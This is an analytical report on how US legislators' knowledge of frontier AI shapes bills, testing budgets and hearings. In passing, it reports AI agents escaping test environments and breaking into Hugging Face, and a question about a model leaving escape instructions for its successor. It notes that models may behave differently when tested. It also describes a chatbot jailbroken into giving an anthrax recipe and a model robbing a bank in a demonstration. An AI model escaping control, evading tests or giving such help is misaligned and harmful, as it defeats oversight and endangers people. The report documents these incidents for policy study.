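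Anthropic's bill makes it harder for the government to intervene. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. A court hearing protects a company from arbitrary orders, but it also takes time, and that delay matters more for a model about to become public than for one the developer can still switch off later.

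### Briefing people and testing what they know

The clauses show how a belief could shape a law, but they don't show that better information changes anyone's mind. No study has compared what legislators know about development practices with how they vote, and the closest evidence comes from two surveys of the public.

For the University of Maryland survey, researchers gave 1,202 US adults short briefings on proposed AI rules in July and August 2025, along with the strongest arguments for and against each. Experts on both sides had reviewed the material. CISSM reports that the arguments against regulating AI programs that make important decisions were convincing to between 59% and 69% of respondents, and the arguments in favour to between 77% and 84%. In the end, 79% supported a mandatory government test before such programs could go into use, and 78% supported government audits of those already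 in use.

Support for the tests barely differed by party, at 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 Annenberg survey in which 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This comparison doesn't show that the briefing closed the gap, because the first survey was about specific safeguards and the Annenberg question was about the government's record under a Republican president.

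The Maryland survey cannot show the briefing's effect, because everyone received the briefing and the published results include no answers from before it. Researchers could have measured the effect by briefing a random half of the sample. With about 600 people in each half and support near 79%, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 5 points. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join, with a response rate of 7.9%. Support for the tests was similar in 2024, at 81%, but this doesn't show how much of the support came from the briefing.

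The survey is also limited because it asked about programs that make decisions in areas such as health care, banking and hiring, not about frontier models in general. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, respondents read that the government would take a preventive approach "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. One respondent, who wanted AI programs to be "functioning to their best ability beforehand", seems to have expected the test to deliver a finished, reliable product.

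Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, measured factual knowledge. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. In a conjoint experiment, each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

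People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. These averages include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

After the experiment, respondents answered three factual questions. They had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. About 3,270 people, or 23%, got all three right. They supported regulation more strongly than the other respondents, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, income and other differences. They also more strongly preferred governments to companies as rule-makers, but their preference for safety over innovation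 was similar to that of the other respondents.

Better-informed respondents differed from less-informed ones on whether AI should be regulated and by whom, but hardly on the purpose. This is weak evidence that knowledge changes judgement. The experiment randomised the proposals but not respondents' knowledge, and people who already wanted regulation may have read more about AI. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance. Carelessness could explain part of the result, since about 39% of respondents failed an attention check, and someone clicking at random would tend to fail the quiz and report only middling support for regulation.

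More importantly, none of the three questions is about development practices. A legislator could answer all of them after reading the news for a week and still believe that a developer's staff get access to a model at the same time as customers.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for governments over companies was 8.6 points stronger. Most members of Congress belong to the first group. If they share its preferences, they may be more willing than their voters to accept risk for the sake of innovation, regardless of what they know about training and testing.

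### Party, interests and events

Many people who follow Congress would say that legislators vote on AI in response to their party, companies, voters and whatever has just gone wrong, without mentioning how well legislators understand AI. There is good evidence for all of these influences.

Lieu and Obernolte, who both trained in computing, led the House's bipartisan AI task force together. When Obernolte and Trahan published an earlier draft of their bill in June 2026, a Democratic commission that Lieu co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Much of the opposition concerned a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Lieu and Obernolte are among the best-qualified people in Congress, but they disagreed about who should make the rules, and a better grasp of how developers train models would not have settled that.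 The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) says that Obernolte combines deep technical understanding with an equal understanding of his party's distaste for intervening in business.

Anthropic's bill is an even clearer case, because the company knows far more about frontier models than any legislator, yet its bill gives the government less power over them than the FRONTIER Act does. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests and political risks ahead of safety. He also quotes a more generous reading from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who considers the bill weaker than FRONTIER but "pretty reasonable". Bullock points out that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weaker shutdown power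 if they feared that a president would use it against a company he disliked. Anthropic had some reason to fear this after June. Legislators cannot work out how far to trust the president by learning more about AI.

Interests also affected the state laws. Legislators added mandatory outside assessments to New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, then removed them before the bills became law. CSIS links the removals to industry opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in a similar law, so its legislature apparently considered the idea workable.

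Opinion in Congress on states' right to pass stronger laws moved quickly. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, and it explicitly targeted California's and New York's frontier laws. By early December, after Democrats had won both houses in the midterm elections, none of the three main federal bills overrode stronger state laws. Trahan no doubt learned more about AI in those months, but the election is a simpler explanation. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Knowledge of AI cannot explain much about that vote, since nearly all senators voted the same way regardless of how much they knew.

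Party leaders also influence legislators' judgements. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a lobbying firm's summary from summer 2026, says that Republicans at first waited for cues from the White House before taking a firm position. In September President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush legislation.

The timing of officials' statements and bills supports the view that events influence their judgements. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in officials' statements after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Sen. Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before deployment, and the Kill Switch Act followed two days later. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*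 (Solender, 2026) reports that in September, a week after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, Sens. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Earlier, local officials' support for regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known.

The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, one day after OpenAI's announcement, but it grew out of a 269-page draft that its sponsors had published in early June. The incident therefore probably affected the attention the bill received more than its contents.

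Legislators also learn about AI development from incidents. Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act by pointing out that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". She could hardly have learned from a public product that this can happen before release. A study that treated the break-in purely as a political shock would miss what legislators learned from it. Researchers could ask legislators before and after such an incident when they think risk begins, and see whether those who change their answer also change the rules they support.

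On present evidence, party, interests and events probably do more than knowledge to decide whether Congress votes on a bill and how much power the bill gives the government. Knowledge more plausibly affects the wording. A sponsor who already wants to regulate developers' staff using models has to know that it happens, and a sponsor who wants to control open weights has to act before they are public. Even this is an inference from the bills' texts, because a clause that seems to reflect ignorance may be a deliberate concession, as the one-way threshold in the FRONTIER Act may be.

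### How much understanding to demand

Critics could object that calling for better-informed legislators helps the companies. If Congress waited until its members fully understood frontier AI, it would never act, leaving the developers' own rules in force. Companies would also be the obvious choice to teach members, and could always find something else that members didn't yet understand. Delay is already a problem, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

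This is a strong objection to demanding full understanding. But a rule based on a mistake can miss its target, and passing it may use up the political will to write a better one. For example, a rule requiring approval at release would not cover a model that only the developer's staff use. A developer could not comply with a duty to shut down every copy of a model once its weights were public.

Legislators need only a few facts to avoid these mistakes, and they can leave the technical details to a regulator. The FRONTIER Act does this by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to write several sets of rules. But a regulator cannot correct an error that Congress has written into the law. If the model in the worked example, with its 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to include it. The Commerce Secretary could not issue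 an emergency order against it, because those orders apply only to models above the threshold.

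## How understanding shapes judgements about budgets

Most of the federal bills compared above would give a government body more work, such as licensing outside assessors or examining models before release. How well it does that work will depend partly on its budget, which Congress sets in a separate vote. Legislators considering a legal minimum for developers' safety spending also have to judge how much the companies spend now, and they have much less information about that.

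### The American and British institutes

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

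For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the president asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), though IFP puts the request at $27 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House's version would cut them slightly further. CAISI could therefore grow while the rest of NIST shrinks, even though it may need NIST's cybersecurity and measurement experts. A separate bill, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

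Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million (about $88 million) a year and priority access to the government's supercomputers. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government set aside £240 million for it in June 2025. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government added £120 million in October, but the document doesn't specify the period this covers, so it would be wrong to treat it as an annual increase.

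Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's. The two ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes the loan. CAISI does not seem to publish a headcount, but AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so by Transformer's ratio CAISI would have roughly 30 people. That is consistent with its budget, since IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and $10 million would therefore pay for 28 people and no computing.

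CAISI has other problems that money would not solve, and legislators could double its budget without seeing any more of its results. In April the administration dismissed its new director within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence but still had no permanent leader. Former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had begun reporting informally to the White House.

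### What it takes to test a model

Testing a frontier model takes skilled people, computing power and access to the model. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it gave them a detailed recipe. This work requires people who can invent such attacks and people who know enough biology to judge whether the recipe would work.

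Staff also have to check the tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, mentions a set of airline customer-service tasks on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. IFP points out that evaluators may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model failed a question or the question was faulty.

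People who can do this are expensive. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. IFP assumes almost exactly the same salary for CAISI. Many of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that such experts were hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

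Computing power costs less than one might expect. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on testing nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 attempts at tasks in all. But it tested each combination only once, and agents' results vary from run to run. On one benchmark, an agent's success rate can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% for eight successes in a row. Running the whole exercise eight times would cost about $320,000. CAISI's $10 million would cover that 31 times if it were spent on nothing else.

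These benchmarks cover skills such as coding and web browsing. Finding the limit of a model's hacking ability can take far more computing power, because an agent may do better the longer it works.

Governments cannot simply buy access to models. Developers give AISI models before release under voluntary agreements, and its researchers do not learn how the companies train the models. In September 2026 AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October Britain's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right to test, where a government can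 enforce one, might help an institute more than a large budget increase.

Outside testing also uses resources that appear in no public budget. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), staff at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI put substantial effort into helping the assessors. The companies also let METR use their models for free, so METR's spending was less than the full cost of its tests.

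IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI needs. A minimal CAISI, which would run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. A fully equipped one would cost $84 million and could carry out all of its tasks in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. IFP budgets contracts at 10% and computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. The $84 million is therefore about $71 million for staff and overheads (84 / 1.18 ≈ 71), $7 million for contracts and $6 million for computing.

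| Amount a year | What it would pay for, or who proposed it |
|---|---|
| $10 million | CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same, with half of the loan |
| $20 million | The House science committee's bill |
| $26 million | IFP's minimal CAISI |
| $27 million or $28 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's fully equipped CAISI |
| About $88 million | AISI's budget of £66 million |
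| About $100 million | Rep. Jay Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI will need |

On these figures, CAISI cannot afford even the minimal version now, and the president's request would just about pay for it. IFP is arguing for a bigger CAISI, so its estimate may be generous. IFP's total is close to AISI's budget, but IFP used AISI's staffing as a guide, so the similarity is not independent support for the estimate. But the $84 million does not include the cost of the licensing, approval and inspection duties in this year's federal bills.

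One of IFP's comparisons looks wrong. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. Total British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, which gives a figure nearer $350 million.

### A testing budget and a training run

Legislators may hear these budgets compared with the cost of building a model. The model in the earlier worked example took 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, and rents for $2.50 an hour, the price that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses. The computing for that run would then cost

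4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> / (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 3,600) × $2.50 ≈ $83 million.

That is within the range of $50 million to $100 million that the same article gives, without a source, for training a frontier model. CAISI's $10 million would pay for 12% of the run, and AISI's $88 million would cover all of it with a little left over. CAISI could not train a frontier model to study, and AISI could do so only by giving up everything else, so both need the companies' models.

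The ratio does not show that either budget is too small for testing. Running a benchmark on a model that cost $80 million to train costs about the same as on one that cost $800 million, if both cost the same to use. The ratio also depends heavily on which model is chosen. A run at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $174 million by the same method, which would cut CAISI's share to 6%. Adding salaries, data and failed experiments would cut it further, without changing what CAISI needs.

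### What developers spend on safety

Frontier developers do not seem to regularly publish the share of staff, computing power or money they devote to safety. Accounting rules require listed companies to report total spending on research and development, but safety is not a separate category within it.

Developers occasionally release figures, but these are hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI's estimate that monitoring requires 20% more computing applies only to the activity it monitors. If that activity uses a tenth of the company's computing, monitoring adds 2% to the total, and if it uses half, monitoring adds 10%.

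The best-known promise dates from July 2023, when OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had not published its total computing power or a schedule for the promise, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise. Even if OpenAI had kept it, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power over time. If computing power doubles every year, an amount equal to 20% at the start is 2.5% after three years.

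In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They based that figure on a judgement about priorities, not on an estimate of what the necessary work would cost.

An auditor would struggle to enforce such a minimum because much of the work has more than one purpose. A developer with a research and development budget of $1 billion might spend $50 million on alignment research and dangerous-capability tests, $100 million on post-training that teaches models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and $150 million on security. Its safety share is 5% if only the first item counts, 15% with the second and 30% with all three. But post-training also makes the product easier to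 sell, and security protects trade secrets. The auditor could confirm every payment and still have no good way to choose between 5% and 30%.

A legislator who thinks of safety as a separate filter added to a finished model might not see why developers can't cleanly separate safety spending from other post-training spending in their accounts.

A spending minimum could also discourage efficiency. A developer that found a way to monitor its agents equally well at half the cost would appear to care less about safety. Legislators could instead ask what share of agents' activity the company monitors or how many people investigate alerts. Companies could manipulate those numbers too, but an inspector could check them against logs and staff rotas.

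### What moves judgements about spending

The clearest measured difference between legislators is by party. In the state survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of building up government expertise in AI. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large (p = 0.002), but the sample included so few Democrats that the margin of error is up to 18 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 13 to 49 points.

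The parties did not differ significantly on funding AI research and development (p = 0.62), although a sample this small could easily miss a gap of 10 points. Republicans may therefore have objected to a larger government more than to spending on AI. The question on expertise did not specify an amount of money. The published results compare the parties, not better- and less-informed legislators, so the party gap on that question is not evidence that either party understood AI better.

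CAISI has supporters in both parties in Congress. At the July hearing Obernolte, a Republican, said it would need closer to $100 million a year, and Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources. FedScoop reports that Obernolte had offered an amendment for $100 million in committee but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the panel's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

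Transformer's sources say instead that a House rule capped the bill at $20 million and stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Both reasons may have played a part. A good estimate of testing costs might have helped if the main obstacle was uncertainty about CAISI's needs, but it would have made no difference to that bill if the obstacle was the cap.

Obernolte told the same hearing that the Hugging Face break-in underscored the urgency of CAISI's work. He had already proposed $100 million in June, so the incident cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may have helped him persuade others. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* likewise mentions incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in its report on the extra money for AISI. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had also shut down websites after AI models found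 critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The shutdowns probably came too late to affect the sum, but the earlier incidents may have.

Legislators may not fund more expertise even when they know it is lacking. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that voters often assume Congress has too many staff, so few members argue for hiring experts even if they know what knowledge they lack. He was talking about Congress's own staff, but a proposal to hire more officials at CAISI could meet the same resistance.

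No study seems to have tested whether knowing more about development practices changes how legislators vote on spending. Such knowledge could plausibly raise the sums they support. A legislator who thinks officials run through a checklist once, at launch, may find $10 million ample, but she would expect testing to continue all year if she knew that developers' staff use models for months before launch and that some abilities are discovered only through testing. The same knowledge could also make her more sceptical, since access is voluntary and passing a test does not prove a model safe. She might then vote to make developers pay for outside assessors and leave CAISI's budget as it is.

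## Hearings, roundtables and company briefings

Legislators can also question the people who train and test frontier models, or hear from them in private. How much they learn depends partly on who picks the speakers and on what happens when an answer is incomplete. The table shows the usual practice in the US Congress, though committees vary.

| Format | Who chooses the speakers | Oath | Members' questions | Public record | Follow-up |
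|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | The chair; the minority party usually invites at least one witness | If the chair wants one | In turn, often about five minutes each | Video, written testimony and often a transcript | Written questions; a subpoena if the majority agrees |
| Roundtable | The organising committee or members | Not usually | Freer discussion | Varies | Nothing formal |
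| Closed forum or members' briefing | Whoever convenes it | No | The convener sets the rules | None, unless the convener publishes one | A report, if the convener writes one |
| Classified briefing | Mostly the agencies that hold the information | Not usually | Only from people cleared to attend | None | More classified material |
| Company briefing | The company | No | Until the time runs out | None | Depends on the company's goodwill |

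A member's five minutes include the witness's answers, so one long reply can use up most of the turn. An oath has limited effect, because knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is a crime even without one, and an oath does not make a witness volunteer information nobody asked for. British select committees choose their own witnesses, usually question them in public and publish a transcript. They can require an oath but rarely do.

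A committee chair can shape a hearing by choosing the witnesses. A photo caption in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) lists the four witnesses at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". All were executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave.

The minority party has fewer options. After the Hugging Face break-in, House Democrats wanted the chief executives of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson could arrange that, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Democrats sent OpenAI written questions instead, including whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. That is a precise question about development, but a company does not have to answer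 a letter from the minority. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 Democrats in all signed letters to the two companies that also called for hearings. From January 2027 their party will control both houses and can call the hearings itself.

### Six Senate hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed study of what witnesses tell Congress about AI. It covers six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. The recordings total 15 hours, or about 43 minutes per witness, including the senators' own speeches.

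Leach's appendix labels each witness by affiliation:

| Label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Industry's share is 38%, 52% or 62%, depending on whether people with mixed or former ties count. The article's main text gives "ten of sixteen", which does not match the appendix. David Evan Harris, whom Leach lists under academia and civil society, had also worked at Meta, and counting him would raise the highest figure to 67%. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", which fits only the counts that include people with mixed or former ties.

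The industry witnesses also had different interests. Only two, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran frontier developers. Three others ran small companies that work on deepfakes, and a firm that sells deepfake detection might well gain from strict rules.

Leach read the testimony for recurring themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values against China. Leach argues that these beliefs make limits on the companies seem futile or unpatriotic and draw attention away from existing harms such as scams and pollution.

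The first belief has the best support. Altman told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Sen. Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. But the largest claim about benefits came from outside the industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed a call to pause the training of the most powerful models, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

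The order of events fits Leach's argument poorly for the other two beliefs. To show that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable, Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who said at the third hearing that the "genie is already out of the bottle", but Sen. Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first. Sen. Chris Coons also raised the contest with Chinese values at the first hearing, while Rijul Gupta, the executive whom Leach quotes warning against the Chinese model, testified at the fifth. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies earlier and elsewhere, but they could equally have got them from newspapers or from years of debate about China.

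Leach chose representative quotations and did not count how often senators accepted, ignored or challenged an industry claim, so the study cannot show which response was most common. Leach was also looking for industry-dominated framings. A reader looking for something else, such as distrust of social media companies, might have found plenty of it in the same 15 hours.

Blumenthal's later conduct suggests that these hearings did not make him reluctant to regulate. Days before the third hearing, he and Sen. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a framework that would have required licences for the most advanced general-purpose models. In September 2026 they wrote in a letter, which Solender quotes, that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Leach's claim about pausing development is better supported. Blumenthal said in 2023 that he did not think a pause would happen,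 and he compared the industry to a gold rush.

Leach's description of the technology is disputed. Leach writes that AI models copy "rather than learning or understanding" and only predict, however large they get. Models do work by prediction, and they can reproduce passages they have seen. But in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and in November mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody had solved either problem before, so the models had no solution to copy. Leach's argument about who speaks at hearings does not depend on this description, but the dismissal of AI's benefits as speculative partly does.

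### A question about rules

At the first hearing, in May 2023, Sen. John Kennedy asked each witness to propose specific rules in plain English. Altman suggested an agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits, and safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape.

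This was a concrete answer, and more useful than most. It also complicates Leach's account, because the head of a leading developer was asking for a regulator with real power. Leach quotes Altman's plea to spare small companies and open-source models but does not discuss the licensing proposal. (A licence can also protect established companies from new rivals, so the proposal need not have been selfless.)

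Altman proposed running the tests before deployment, and neither he nor Kennedy mentioned what a model might do while it was still inside the company. Three years later, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules and whether he made a lot of money, but not who would run the tests or when staff would start using the model.

At that hearing, Altman also described OpenAI's approach to releasing models. Leach quotes him contrasting giving institutions time to adapt with building a powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". Leach objects that this contrast leaves out the option of not building the system. It also leaves out internal deployment.

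### Closed forums and an open roundtable

In 2023 Sen. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced three senators-only briefings on AI, including the first classified one for the whole Senate (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings*). About 70 senators attended the classified briefing on 11 July, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. The speakers were officials such as the deputy defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, so it presumably dealt more with military and intelligence uses than with how companies train models.

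Nine AI Insight Forums followed, with guests from industry, civil rights groups, labour unions and universities. Neither the press nor the public could watch. At the first forum, senators could submit questions only in writing. Schumer and three colleagues from both parties wrote a report in May 2024. In it, they recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it (Jalonick, 2024).

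*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) is the best-developed criticism of the forums. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to Schumer in June 2023 to ask for public hearings and the release of the briefing materials. They argue that executives got extraordinary access, that the Senate never released a full record, and that the final report had little on safeguards. The website Tech Policy Press had to compile an independent account of who attended and what they discussed.

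Without a full record, nobody can check whether an executive described his company's testing accurately in 2023, or whether the company has since changed it. Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills. That claim is harder to accept, because the six hearings Leach studied were held in public in the same two years, with transcripts, and did not lead to a federal law on frontier developers either.

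Committees can question the same witness both privately and publicly. In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced a private hearing and a public one over fears that advanced chips could have reached China. He did little to ease lawmakers' concerns, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

In April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable, an informal alternative to a hearing, with AI executives, academics and people introducing AI at large companies. The topic was "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", and members raised subjects from the climate to the war with Iran. Rep. Eric Burlison wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms. The Associated Press reports that many members also worried about Mythos, which Anthropic had just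 announced, so a developer's own announcement had helped to shape the discussion.

Rep. Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Atkinson's answer didn't cover what developers test for or what they do when a model fails. Crane had asked a yes-or-no question. If he had asked which results would make a company stop a training run, an executive on the panel might have had to give details.

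### Private briefings by companies

Much of the contact between developers and Congress is private. The House Homeland Security Committee held several such sessions in the first half of 2026. In March, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark met privately with members of both parties to discuss security matters, including how others can copy advanced systems. Anthropic was suing at the time over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk (Thomas, 2026, *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*). The dispute came up only briefly in the meeting, but a company suing the government has an obvious reason to want support in Congress.

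In April the committee's staff had separate classified sessions with OpenAI and Anthropic about their new models' implications for cybersecurity, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Separate sessions let staff ask both companies the same question and compare the answers, and neither company can adjust its reply to match the other's.

Members saw a demonstration of how models altered to remove their safeguards could help somebody plan a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, Rep. August Pfluger called it "very scary" and said he wanted guardrails. At a session in June, Anthropic had Mythos break into a banking system, take money out of people's accounts, and then find and fix the weakness it had used. The committee's chair, Rep. Andrew Garbarino, said, "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary" (The News International's *'It's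 scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026)). He also warned that most of his colleagues did not grasp what the technology meant, according to Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026).

A demonstration can correct a serious mistake very quickly. A member who thinks of AI as a tool for summarising letters will probably not think so after watching it rob a bank. But it shows that a model can do something, not how often it succeeds. If a model managed a task in only 10% of attempts, a presenter who made 20 attempts beforehand would still have at least one success to show with a probability of

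1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88,

or 88%. Nothing suggests that Anthropic selected its demonstration in this way, and Mythos may well succeed nearly every time. But a member could ask how many attempts it took, whether the safeguards were on and how closely the bank's system resembled a real one. The demonstration also promoted a product that Anthropic was selling to selected customers. None of these reports describes members asking how Anthropic had tested Mythos or when its staff had begun to use it, though they could have done so in private.

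Party leaders have their own meetings with AI executives. In September Johnson proposed that Congress meet top AI executives. On the 29th he appeared beside President Trump, Huang, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg after a White House meeting and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). That month the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump. Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary and says it includes measures such as internal and external auditors to assess safety.

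### Schumer's demand for a classified briefing

On 14 September 2026, six days after an Anthropic researcher's public resignation had alarmed Washington, Schumer, now the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* lists three subjects for the briefing: the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. On testing, Schumer wanted administration officials to explain how they test models before deployment and assess severe risks. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), his statement did not name any officials or give a date.

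The senators had good reason to ask. An executive order in June had invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished its framework for testing them by early August but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or reveal which companies had taken part. However, Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process productive.

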